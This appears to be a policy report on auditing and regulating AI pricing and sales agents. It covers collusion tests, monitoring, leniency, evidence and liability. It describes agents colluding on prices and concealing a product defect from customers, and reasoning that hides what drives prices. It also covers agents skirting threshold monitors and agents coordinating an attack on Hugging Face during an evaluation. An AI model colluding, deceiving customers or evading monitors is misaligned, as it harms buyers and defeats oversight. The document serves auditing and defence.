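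The auditor can start with one price the agent charged, such as £140 for a room on Friday, and list everything that could have affected it, including the hotel's own bookings, rates on public websites and a forecast from the vendor. The forecast needs the closest look because it may draw on other hotels' bookings. With the vendor's help, the auditor can set up two fictional hotels in a test system and change one hotel's bookings while keeping all public information the same. If the recommended rate for the other hotel changes, confidential data is probably passing between clients. The CMA also advises firms to audit input data and statistical methods where necessary, even if the tool comes from another company.

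The vendor may share outputs more widely than the firm expects. For example, it may use the rates the hotel accepts to train a model for other clients, or show them on a dashboard that competitors can see. A contract that forbids this is useful, but the auditor should also ask the vendor to show how its system keeps each client's data separate.

### Reviewing prompts and written rules

A prompt review covers the agent's standing instructions, its sales or profit targets and any notes it has written for itself. The CMA suggests "linguistic stress testing", or checking how the agent responds to different wordings. The hotel could write ten versions of its pricing prompt that a manager would consider equivalent and run each in the same simulated market. If one version produces competitive prices and another produces prices near the monopoly level, the hotel should not let branch managers edit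 the prompt freely.

The CMA also suggests adding explicit constraints against collusion. These take almost no effort to write, but they have had mixed results in experiments.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested several measures on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the usual two-firm market, where the competitive price is 1.47. Garra gave the agents the profitability wording that had produced the highest prices in Fish's experiments. The table shows each measure's average over seven runs. Garra calculates the collusion index from prices, not profits.

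| Measure | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

The damages in each round equalled the firm's accumulated overcharges multiplied by the estimated chance of detection, which rose with the average price. These damages were subtracted from the firm's profit. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and Garra found no clear evidence that they worked out why it was lower.

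Prices fell even further when Garra added a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level. They ended below the competitive price for a market with three sellers, and a regulator may not want prices that low. All of these results come from one model, and seven runs per measure are too few to estimate how much better damages work than a warning.

In a larger experiment, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with enforcement. Two firms' agents decided how much to produce of two products. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules. Collusion meant dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product.

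With no rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. With a written prohibition in the prompt, 44.4% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prohibition seemed to worsen collusion between pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. With monitored rules and sanctions, the overall share fell to 5.6%.

The monitoring program applied fixed thresholds to the firms' output and did not use a language model. A firm that crossed a threshold got a warning, then fines that began at 35% of its profit for the round and could reach 100%, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. A firm could also earn back its good standing. In the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the agents kept breaking the rules despite the penalties.

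The reduction in collusion may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers measured collusion by how concentrated and specialised production was, and the monitoring program tracked the same two things. An agent could have stayed just below the thresholds without competing much harder. Total profits did fall by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that.

The researchers' reasoning about deterrence is simple. Sanctions work if

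chance of being caught × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If coordination earns a hotel an extra £2,000 a week and monitoring catches it in a quarter of weeks, the penalty each time must be at least £8,000 to offset the gain, whereas an instruction in the agent's prompt not to coordinate carries no penalty.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports another experiment, in which a copy of the same small DeepSeek model acted as a warden and fined the sellers. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. The fines were a few per cent of profit, which may have been too little. Garra's deductions were also small by the end of his runs, but they grew automatically with the overcharge, so an agent could learn which prices caused them.

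The same small model reacted badly to written constraints. Telling it to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, and adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised it to 2.07, above the monopoly price. The sellers also earned less. These instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, and Keppo's GPT-5-mini agents cut their prices sharply when told not to collude. A firm should therefore include a constraint but test it on the model it uses, since wording that lowers one model's prices may raise another's.

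### Running the tests

Before launch, the auditor should test the pricing agent in a simulated market and the chat agent in conversations with planted facts. Prices alone can neither show collusion nor rule it out, so the auditor should also force a price cut, as Tran and Yu did. They warn that a published audit shows designers what auditors look for. The auditor should therefore vary the products, the costs and the timing of the price cut.

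A test with no failures doesn't rule out that an agent sometimes conceals defects. If an agent conceals a defect at a rate of p, the chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 5%, 60 runs would all come out clean about 4.6% of the time, so 60 clean runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 5%.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
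|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Suppose 2,000 guests a month book rooms next to building work. An agent that passed 60 runs could still be misleading almost 100 of them each month, while one that passed 3,000 runs would probably mislead no more than two. If an auditor finds one concealment, showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,750 runs in total instead of 3,000.

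The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. An auditor who asks the same question about the same room 3,000 times learns little about how the agent answers questions about other rooms. A better audit would vary the fact, the customer's wording and the language, and include more tests where a mistake would harm a customer most.

The computing cost of an audit need not be high. Garra spent roughly $100 on experiments that included 84 market runs of 300 rounds, or a little over a dollar per run. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $3,600, though a more expensive model could cost many times more. The staff who design realistic tests and read the results will probably cost more than the computing.

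### Testing groups of agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among others. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues that a group of agents does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately in a security evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were taking part.

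The incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary business agents would do anything similar, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and was using models with fewer refusals. Anderson also thinks agents were unlikely to find the others unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. But testing one agent alone could not have shown how it would respond to hundreds of others.

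A firm can't leave this testing to the developer either. Anderson found few tests of groups of agents in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. The only ones he found were the Arena version of Vending-Bench and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

The hotel chain should therefore test its pricing, chat and purchasing agents together, with the shared files and message channels they will have in use. It should then add agents that play rival hotels, some running the same model and some running others. The chat agent might tell a rival's shopping agent about next month's rates, and the pricing agent might later read the reply. Neither agent would have done much wrong by itself, and an auditor who looked at each log separately could miss the exchange. Agents may also communicate covertly, so the auditor should read their messages and also compare their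 prices with and without a channel between them.

### Why reading the agent's reasoning is not enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they choose a price, and this text is worth reading for signs of collusion. A note such as "keep the rate at £140 so the Grand doesn't start a price war" is a good reason to investigate, but an audit should not end just because no such note turns up.

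*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park) compared nine models' written reasoning with their behavior. A separate model extracted each agent's claims about cause and effect from its reasoning, such as a claim that the rival's price influenced the agent's own. The researchers then used statistical tests on the history of prices, sales and profits to find which factors helped predict later values. They scored the match between the claims and the test results on a scale from 0 to 1.

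GPT-5 had the closest match between reasoning and behaviour in the two-seller market, 0.94, but still priced above the competitive level. It also did so with three sellers, where its collusion index was 0.27. An auditor looking for a mismatch would have had little reason to investigate it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, had a much worse match of 0.68. But it was open about its intentions and priced cooperatively when it wrote about cooperating, so an auditor looking for cooperative language would have caught it. Across the nine models, the match was not significantly related to the level of collusion, although nine is a small sample for ruling out a relationship.

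Researchers can also change an agent's prices without visibly changing its reasoning. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, they altered the small DeepSeek model's internal activity while it was reasoning. The collusion index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the direction and strength of the change. A model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and a panel of seven models did no better at telling the cases apart. A company that buys access to a commercial model usually can't make this artificial intervention. Still, the result means an auditor cannot clear an agent just because its reasoning looks innocent.

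If Tran and Yu are right that pricing outcomes are insufficient on their own, Lee and Park go too far in concluding that regulators should mainly audit those outcomes. A sensible audit would use the price level to decide which agents to examine, force a price cut to see what keeps the price up, and check the agents' written reasoning for leads.

### Limits, logs and repeat tests

Even a well-tested agent will meet situations that nobody tested, so the hotel can limit how far the agent may move a rate in a day, how much it may spend and whom it may contact, and require a person's approval for anything beyond that. The auditor should check how the hotel chose those limits. A maximum price limits the harm to guests, but a high minimum price can stop the agent from undercutting rivals, so the minimum should reflect the hotel's costs rather than a competitor's usual rate.

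A business that can stop its agent also needs a plan for what to do next. In August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2013), staff responded by removing the new software from the other seven, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading. A hotel would lose money more slowly, but it should still rehearse stopping the agent and know which price list it will use instead.

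The logs should record the model version, the prompt, the data the agent retrieved, its messages, its decision and any approval by staff. Auditors can routinely use them to rerun a decision and see what caused it, and they may later serve as evidence. The US Department of Justice asks what companies do to preserve electronic messages, including those on services that delete them automatically. Companies would be prudent to apply the same preservation policy to messages between agents.

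Each change of model or prompt makes earlier tests less reliable. Vendors sometimes update a model without any action by the customer, so the contract should require advance notice. After each change, the firm could run a short test of a few hundred conversations and a handful of markets, then run the full set if the results change or the vendor has replaced the model. An agent that keeps notes can also change its behaviour without any edits, which is a reason to run the short test every month as well.

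A company can also check an agent's real transactions. The questions in the US guidance include whether a company evaluates price changes for possible price fixing and whether it monitors decisions made by AI. The hotel could flag weeks when its rates rose but its costs and bookings did not. If it uses a language model to read the logs, that model should come from a different family than the agent's, as Anderson recommends, because similar models may fail in the same situations.

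### Reporting incidents

Staff need to know in advance which incidents to report. These should include contact between an agent and a competitor, a false answer from an agent about a material fact, the use of data the firm had not approved, and a failed attempt to stop an agent. One named person should receive the reports and have the authority to switch the agent off.

Delay in reporting an agent's mistakes is expensive because the agent repeats them. Suppose a shop's agent tells ten customers a day that a £120 drill has no known defects, although the battery often fails. If a staff member's report reaches someone who can act on it within two days, the shop may have to refund 20 customers, at a cost of £2,400. If the report takes eight weeks, the shop may have to refund 560 customers, at a cost of £67,200 before any fine.

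A firm that is slow to detect its agents' misconduct may also learn of it from outsiders. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In an antitrust case, a company that investigates late can lose its chance of leniency, which generally depends on reporting a cartel before others do.

Firms usually have no general legal duty to report that a pricing agent has coordinated with a rival's or that a sales agent has misled customers, but they must report some kinds of harm. For example, if a hotel's agent leaks guests' personal data in the EU or the UK, the hotel normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection regulator. An incident plan should list each reporting deadline and who is responsible for meeting it.

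### Who audits, and under what duty

| Auditor | Source of the duty | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Company policy, with prosecutors as possible later readers | Prompts, logs and costs, but seldom the vendor's model | They work for people who gain from higher margins |
| Paid outside auditor | A contract, or a statute in a few areas | Whatever the client and vendor allow | The client chooses and pays the auditor |
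| Regulator or court-appointed monitor | A statute or court order | Can usually demand documents and data | Has time for only a few firms |

Most deployers will rely on internal staff, who know the business and can test an agent the day it changes. The US Department of Justice judges the independence of such staff by asking whom they report to, how often they meet the board and whether management has refused them resources. It expects less formality from small companies. For a shop with five employees, an audit might consist of a list of tools, a few written questions to the vendor and an afternoon of test conversations each month.

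New audit laws mostly don't cover the businesses that use AI agents, such as hotels and shops. Neither Illinois's SB 315 nor California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make a hotel chain audit its pricing agent. SB 315 is aimed at large developers of the most capable models. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, and the public could report auditors' misconduct to that agency.

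New York City requires deployers to have their tools audited, but only in hiring. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The law largely lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, so nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking it. A similar law for pricing agents would need a clearer definition of who is covered, and perhaps a public register.

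Outside auditors may report falsely when the companies they audit choose and pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and they knew that others might repeat their measurements. They reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Regulators could copy this arrangement for AI agents by having large vendors pay into a central fund and a second team rerun a sample of the tests.

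Trade secrets limit what an auditor can see. A vendor may refuse to reveal its model or training data, and a hotel will not want outsiders to know its costs. The hotel's worry is reasonable, because an auditor working for several competing hotels could pass sensitive information between them. Without access to these secrets, auditors can still run conversations and forced price cuts through the interface customers use, and publish only the results. But confirming that a vendor keeps its clients' data separate requires access to the vendor's systems. A court-appointed monitor like RealPage's can get that access, while a hotel usually has to negotiate for it in its contract.

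### Trading algorithms as a precedent

Investment firms in the EU have worked under detailed rules for automated trading since January 2018, set out in the financial markets directive MiFID II and Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589. A firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems before using it or making a substantial change. It then launches the algorithm with preset limits, for example on the number and value of orders.

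The firm must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm records who made each material change, who approved it and when. Every year, it reviews its algorithms and controls, and its risk managers write a report that senior management approves. The national regulator can ask for details of the trading strategies and the test results.

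These rules cover most steps of an agent audit and show that firms can operate under such requirements. They also keep trade secrets private, because the firm keeps its records and gives them only to the regulator. Alerts within five seconds would be excessive for a hotel, but it could easily adopt the separate test environment, the limited launch and the record of changes.

The comparison is limited because the trading rules are meant to prevent disorderly markets and manipulation, so an algorithm could pass every test and still keep prices high alongside its rivals. Investment firms also need a licence, so the regulator knows who they are and can withdraw the licence, whereas a competition authority has no list of the shops that use pricing agents.

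### Certifying agents before use

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring agents that reason in writing to pass a test of their behaviour before they make decisions that affect markets. The law would assume that a firm using such an agent intends to collude, and the firm would have to show through the agent's behaviour that it does not undermine competition. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them.

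Auditing agents is justified because other evidence of collusion may be lacking. The firm's prompt may be innocent and the agent's reasoning uninformative, even though customers pay the same price as they would to a cartel. An authority that waits for proof of intent may never get it.

Critics can reply that high prices in a small simulated market may not carry over to real ones. The proposal's supporters answer that real markets have stable groups of sellers and predictable seasons, which make coordination easier. Some do, but simulations also leave out features of real markets that make coordination harder, such as customers who bargain.

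Critics also object that it would be odd to forbid software to follow rivals' prices when people may do so. Supporters reply that the law tolerates this in people because it is hard to sustain and hard to prove, and that AI agents remove the difficulty. This is a fair argument for treating agents differently only if they coordinate reliably outside the laboratory. The main experiments behind the proposal used a small model from 2025, and results from larger commercial models have varied widely.

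The hardest practical problem is deciding what to certify. Certifying a model alone would mean little, because the same model can collude under one prompt and compete under another. If the certificate covered both the model and the prompt, the tool would need recertifying whenever a manager edited the prompt. Large vendors could afford this, but small sellers might have to buy a certified tool from one of them. Many competitors could then end up using the same few tools, which makes coordination more likely.

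For now, certification makes the most sense for pricing tools that a vendor sells to several competitors. One test would cover many firms, and the vendor could lock the parts of the prompt that affect how the agent responds to rivals. Large sellers that build their own agents could follow rules like those for trading algorithms, under which they would run their own tests and give a regulator the results on request. A small shop that runs its own agent in a market with many sellers can do little harm to competition, and the cost of a certificate would probably exceed the benefit to its customers.

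## Detecting and proving a breach

A competition authority can notice collusion in prices or hear about it from an insider. Either way, it then needs evidence of what the agents did and what the people running them knew.

### Screening prices

A price screen is a statistical search for patterns that cartels tend to leave in prices or bids. One is a price that hardly moves, because cartel members find it hard to agree on every change. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2006) studied suppliers that had rigged bids. After the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. Other screens look for sudden price jumps that costs do not explain, or for bidders that seem to take turns winning contracts. Idowu and colleagues describe electricity regulators that watch for prices bunching together and generators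 withholding capacity at the same time. Researchers have also trained software on past cartel cases to recognise rigged tenders, and some of these tools work even when only a few bidders collude.

Competing firms can produce the same price patterns as colluding ones. If three petrol stations all add 6p a litre on a Tuesday, they may have agreed to, or they may all have paid more for fuel on Monday. Two shops that charge the same price for a phone charger may be choosing not to undercut each other, or each may use software that matches the lowest price online. A price may also stay the same because costs haven't changed.

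AI agents make screening harder. Rival agents that run on the same model may change their prices at the same moment without reacting to one another, and Idowu and colleagues think the fundamental problem in monitoring agents is distinguishing such correlation from coordination. Agents that coordinate don't need a meeting to change a price, so they could change prices every hour and pass a screen designed to find rigid prices.

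An authority can test the claim that higher costs caused a price rise by checking whether prices came down when costs did. If wholesale fuel rose by 6p in March and fell back in June, stations that kept the extra 6p need another explanation. The authority can also compare prices with those in a nearby town where stations buy the same fuel but set prices by hand. Neither check is conclusive, since stations that aren't colluding are often slow to pass on lower costs too.

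Even an accurate screen will mostly raise false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, and sellers collude in 20 of them. The screen correctly flags 18 of those 20 (90%) but also flags 49 of the 980 markets without collusion (5%). Only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct. That share depends heavily on how common collusion is, which nobody knows.

| Colluding markets in 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
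|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

A second, equally accurate test would help a great deal if its errors had different causes. Running it on the 67 flagged markets would leave about 16 colluding markets and two or three innocent ones, so nearly nine flags in ten would be correct. But two screens that use the same prices will both flag an innocent market where a cost rise looks like collusion, so the second test needs other data, such as supplier invoices.

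A 27% chance of collusion is a good reason to open an inquiry and ask for those invoices, but it doesn't prove collusion. Brazil's competition authority brought proceedings over airlines' pricing algorithms and dropped them in 2019 for lack of evidence of an explicit agreement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The CMA screens for algorithmic collusion and uses the results alongside legal and economic analysis.

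A data flow can also raise suspicion. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, reports that in February 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared competitively sensitive information through a hotel data tool. Investigators can confirm or rule out a data flow much more directly from documents than from prices.

### Rewarding people who come forward

Leniency lets the first cartel member that confesses escape the fines imposed on the others. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by reporting the European truck cartel. The CMA's *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025) guarantees immunity from fines to the first firm that reports a cartel the CMA isn't already investigating, and immunity from prosecution to its cooperating staff. The first firm to come forward after an investigation has begun can have its fine cut by up to 100%, and later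 ones by up to 50%. Every applicant must admit to the cartel, leave it, hand over its evidence and keep cooperating.

The CMA's *Cartels* (2025) reports that the CMA received nearly 250 leniency applications in 12 years. Cases with a leniency applicant led to more than £355 million in penalties and the disqualification of 24 company directors.

The new guidance, which took effect on 28 October 2025, explicitly covers rivals that exchange confidential pricing plans through a company that lets them use a shared algorithm. That company can also apply for leniency, as a facilitator. A vendor that pools six hotels' data therefore has a reason to confess before any of them, and each hotel has to consider that the vendor might confess first.

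Authorities also pay individuals for information. In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million for information that led to charges over rigged online auctions of used cars. According to *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*, a whistleblower can receive 15% to 30% of the money collected if the criminal recovery is at least $1 million and the crime affected the postal service. In the car case, sending the cars' titles by post met the postal condition. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels, including algorithmic ones.

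The American reward can be much larger, but it depends on the government recovering money in a criminal case, and its cases against RealPage and the landlords using RealPage's software have been civil. An engineer who reported a similar tool would apparently get nothing from this programme if the case ended in a civil settlement.

Glad expects software to increase the number of possible witnesses. Only a few executives might know about a traditional cartel, and they have strong reasons to keep quiet. A shared pricing tool also involves the engineers who built it, the data scientists who chose its inputs, the product managers who approved the design and the account managers who sold it to competitors. Many of them gain little from their customers' higher prices. They can also explain records that an investigator might misread, for example by describing what a particular setting does. But Glad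 warns that employees who took part in the misconduct may be personally liable, which could keep some of them silent.

Glad also tells companies that an employee may report first if a committee spends weeks deciding whether to confess. Defence lawyers object that a paid witness is biased. Glad replies that executives who testify under leniency have equally strong incentives, and that prosecutors check what such witnesses say against documents and data. An agent's logs, for example, can confirm an engineer's account of what the tool read.

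Rewards for reporting collusion have no effect until a human knows about it. Suppose two hotels' agents agree on minimum rates by private message, and nobody at either hotel reads the messages until a compliance officer, perhaps, finds them in the logs. The hotel can then stop the agent and apply for leniency. If it leaves the agent running, the date the officer read the messages becomes evidence of what the hotel knew. If the agents only followed each other's public rates, leniency probably won't help the hotel, because an applicant must admit to taking part in a cartel, and following public rates normally doesn't amount to one.

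### What an agent's records can prove

Glad argues that investigators will have more evidence as collusion moves into software, because every automated bid, query and change of settings leaves a record. Each record's value as evidence depends on what the authority is trying to prove.

| Record | An agreement | What people knew | A withheld fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Instructions to spare or follow a named rival | What result staff asked for | Instructions to avoid a subject |
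| Parameter changes | Matching changes at two rivals on the same day | Who made and approved each change | The date someone removed a warning |
| Data feeds | Rivals' confidential data in a common tool | Little, without the contract or sales material | The agent had access to the fact |
| Queries | A search for a rival's planned prices | What staff asked the agent about rivals | The agent retrieved the fact before it answered |
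| Messages | An offer and an acceptance | Only what a person read or wrote | What the agent told the customer |

Settings are much stronger evidence when the authority has them from both firms. In the poster case, each seller set its software to undercut everyone except the other. When this failed, according to Mondaq's copy of the Goodwin alert, one employee emailed the other firm: "Presume your software is broken, so had to remove you from ignore list." One firm could decide on its own to put a competitor on its ignore list, for instance to avoid a price war with a larger seller. But if two firms add each other within an hour, that is hard to explain without contact between them.

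An agent's own notes are harder to use as evidence. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Such a note is a good reason to look for the messages to rivals, but unlike the same sentence in a sales director's diary, it doesn't show that any person at the firm knew. An agent's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what drives its prices.

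TechRepublic describes Claude Opus 5 noting that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later moving towards similar coordination. Glad says American prosecutors have to prove only that the conduct was intentional, so they wouldn't need such a note to show that the defendant knew it was a crime. The note would matter more if a manager had read it and done nothing.

Investigators can also rerun an agent's decision with one thing changed, which, as Garra points out, is impossible with a person. An authority that suspects a hotel's agent used a rival's bookings to set a Friday rate could rerun the decision 200 times with that data and 200 times without it. If the average rate was £139 with the data and £121 without it (again invented numbers), the data influenced the price. The authority would still need the contract or the vendor's brochure to show that the hotel knew where the data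 came from.

To prove that an agent withheld a fact, an investigator has to put the records in chronological order. A log might show that a shop's agent retrieved information about a drill's battery defect at 10:02, that the customer asked about known problems at 10:04, and that the agent replied "none" at 10:05. A consumer authority would need little more than this. A fraud claim would normally also require proof that a person knew, such as a supervisor who had read similar chats and let them continue.

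### How the evidence disappears

The poster cartel lasted more than four years, and a system that deleted its logs after 90 days would have kept records of only the last three months. By the time an authority investigates, the vendor may also have retired the model, so nobody can rerun the decision. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Investigators can account for this randomness by running the prompt many times, but only if they still have the model and the prompt.

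A foreign vendor may hold the records. In January 2024 the Court of Appeal in London held that the CMA could require the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen to produce documents held abroad. Such a demand would be much harder to enforce against a small vendor with no office or assets in the UK.

Authorities already punish firms that destroy evidence. Baker McKenzie's *Europe* lists fines for deleting WhatsApp messages, including €1.84 million in the Netherlands in 2019 and €2.4 million in Poland in 2023. The Dutch authority reduced the fine by 20% because the company reported the deletions and supplied further evidence against itself. In both cases, employees deleted messages once they knew about an inspection. A firm whose logs expire automatically before anyone suspects wrongdoing usually hasn't broken a rule against destroying evidence.

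Software can also prevent evidence from being created. *The Dark Side of Computational Antitrust*, a Wolters Kluwer post, describes Lexverify, a British product that flags legally risky phrases in an email before the employee sends it. Its author built a prototype at a hackathon and found that free language models could easily spot wording that might serve as evidence in a competition case, and could suggest a safer version. A manager could use such a tool to fix prices with a rival without leaving an incriminating email.

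These tools have a legitimate use, because careless wording can make lawful conduct look like a cartel. Goodwin recommends tools that alert the legal team after an employee has sent a message, and warns that authorities may increase the penalty if a firm uses one to hide misconduct. No authority had issued guidance on these tools by March 2026. The Wolters Kluwer post suggests going further by forwarding flagged emails to the competition authority as part of a leniency procedure, though its author admits there is less commercial incentive to build such a product.

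A firm using an AI agent wouldn't need a separate tool to keep competitors out of the agent's notes. One line in the prompt telling the agent not to mention them there could do this without changing any prices. If the firm had to keep old versions of its prompts, that line would be useful evidence.

### Record-keeping, expert access and presumptions

Legislators could require firms to keep their agents' records. The EU's AI Act will require businesses that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but a hotel's pricing agent is not on the high-risk list. Six months would also be too short for antitrust cases, since private plaintiffs in the United States normally have four years to sue.

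Storage costs are a weak argument against a longer retention period. If the record of each hourly pricing decision takes up 20 kilobytes, a year of records takes up about 175 megabytes. Customer conversations are harder to justify keeping because they contain personal data, which firms in the EU and the UK may not keep for longer than necessary. A sensible law might require firms to keep pricing logs for five years but let them delete customer conversations sooner, or remove the names.

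Goodwin advises firms to record each algorithm's inputs, logic and outputs, and how they made decisions while developing it. It also advises firms that buy a vendor's tool to state in writing that they chose it for their own purposes and not because rivals use it. An authority should probably give that statement little weight unless the other records support it, because a cartel member could write the same thing.

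Firms may refuse to hand over their pricing software because it is a trade secret. In March 2026 the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported proposals to let court-appointed experts inspect algorithms on site. Lee Jung-hee, an economist at Chung-Ang University, suggested allowing access only to the algorithms of firms already under suspicion and modeling the process on technology-theft cases, where experts examine trade secrets.

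This would protect the secret from competitors. A court order should also let the expert run the agent with different inputs, because the code alone would reveal little. Choi Seung-jae, a law professor at Sejong University, says the South Korean authority would still have to prove an agreement.

When records are missing, a court can sometimes presume what they contained. A US federal judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. In Epic Games' lawsuit over Google's app store, Google had let employees' chats delete automatically after 24 hours, and in 2023 the judge told the jury that it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. EU law on antitrust damages lets national courts treat a point as proven against a party that destroys relevant evidence.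 The presumption in *Eturas* would not help with missing logs, because it depends on a firm knowing about a common scheme and failing to distance itself from it.

A stricter rule could cover any firm that fails to produce logs it was legally required to keep, even if it lost them through carelessness. The presumption should then be limited to what the missing log would have shown. If a vendor sent rivals' bookings to a hotel's system and the hotel can't show what its agent did with them, a court could fairly presume that the agent used them. Presuming a whole cartel would go too far. In the screening example, 49 of the 67 flagged markets had no collusion, and a shop in one of them could be fined for collusion when its only fault was poor record-keeping.

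### Leniency between agents

Idowu and colleagues consider whether anti-cartel rules designed for people could work on the agents themselves. In their version of leniency, the first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs escapes a penalty, and agents that report later get less leniency.

They also describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) to protect an agent that cuts its price. In the phone-charger example, a shop that cuts its price earns £200 a day instead of £250 once its rival matches the cut. Under a rule like Banerjee's, an online marketplace could promise to top up the shop's earnings to £250, but only if the rival responded by cutting its own price. Either shop could then undercut the other without losing money. Both would rush to cut first, and prices would return to the competitive level. In theory, the marketplace would never have to pay.

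In practice it would have to distinguish punishment from an ordinary competitive response. Idowu and colleagues add that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

Agents don't always need a reward to break an agreement. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a Vending-Bench test in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Customers benefit when a deal is broken, at least for a while, but the authority doesn't learn about the deal unless an agent also reports it.

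Getting agents to report collusion is harder. An agent might make a false report to get a competitor suspended, and an overseer would find its account harder to verify than an email. An agent that has learned to charge high prices may not identify this as collusion, so it would not report it. The threat of a penalty is also weak, because a firm can reset an agent or modify it slightly and present it as a new one. Immunity gives an agent an incentive to report only if somebody has made it part of the agent's goal, and a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to do that.

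Rules that don't depend on what an agent knows should be easier to transfer. In a sealed-bid tender, each supplier submits one secret price, so an agent can undercut the others before they can respond. Idowu and colleagues also cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which collusion among Q-learning agents fell almost to zero as the penalty for pricing above the market average increased. In a real market, however, that rule could also penalize a seller who charged more for a better product.

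Idowu and colleagues also propose "shadow agents" that watch prices and messages without selling anything. Such an agent has no sales target to protect. Because it will still raise false alarms, it should report to a person at the firm who can check the logs and stop the pricing agent, not directly to outsiders. If the logs confirm that the agents made a deal, the firm can apply for leniency before a rival or employee reports it.

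## Assigning liability and setting penalties

Logs may prove that an agent hid a defect, but they don't settle who should pay. The agent has no money, and the retailer, the vendor and the developer may each blame the others.

### One hidden defect

Suppose a British retailer sells a cordless drill for £120. In March the drill's maker warns the retailer that many batteries fail after about three months, and a stock clerk adds the warning to the product data. The retailer bought its AI sales agent from a vendor, and the agent runs on a developer's model. The vendor gave the agent standing instructions, which the retailer cannot see, to keep customers positive about every product. The retailer has added a sales target.

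In May a customer asks whether the drill has any known problems. The agent retrieves the battery warning and answers "none". In June a supervisor at the retailer reads several similar conversations but leaves the agent running until July. The battery fails in August, and the customer spends £80 hiring another drill to finish his kitchen.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it could have done |
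|---|---|---|---|
| Drill's maker | The battery | How often it failed | Recalled the drill |
| Retailer | The sales target and the decision to use the agent | The defect from March, the false answers from June | Tested the agent on known defects |
| Vendor | The hidden instructions | Nothing about this drill | Removed the instruction or shown it to the retailer |
| Developer | The model's training | That its models sometimes omit facts when they have a target | Trained the model differently or warned the vendor |
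| Supervisor | The power to stop the agent | The false answers from June | Stopped it in June |

Most of the table is irrelevant to this customer, because the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a retailer to supply goods of satisfactory quality however careful it was. The law presumes that a fault appearing within six months was there at delivery. The customer can ask for a repair or replacement, then for his money back, and can probably claim the hire cost too. The retailer could have avoided liability for the battery by pointing out the defect before the sale, but its agent did not.

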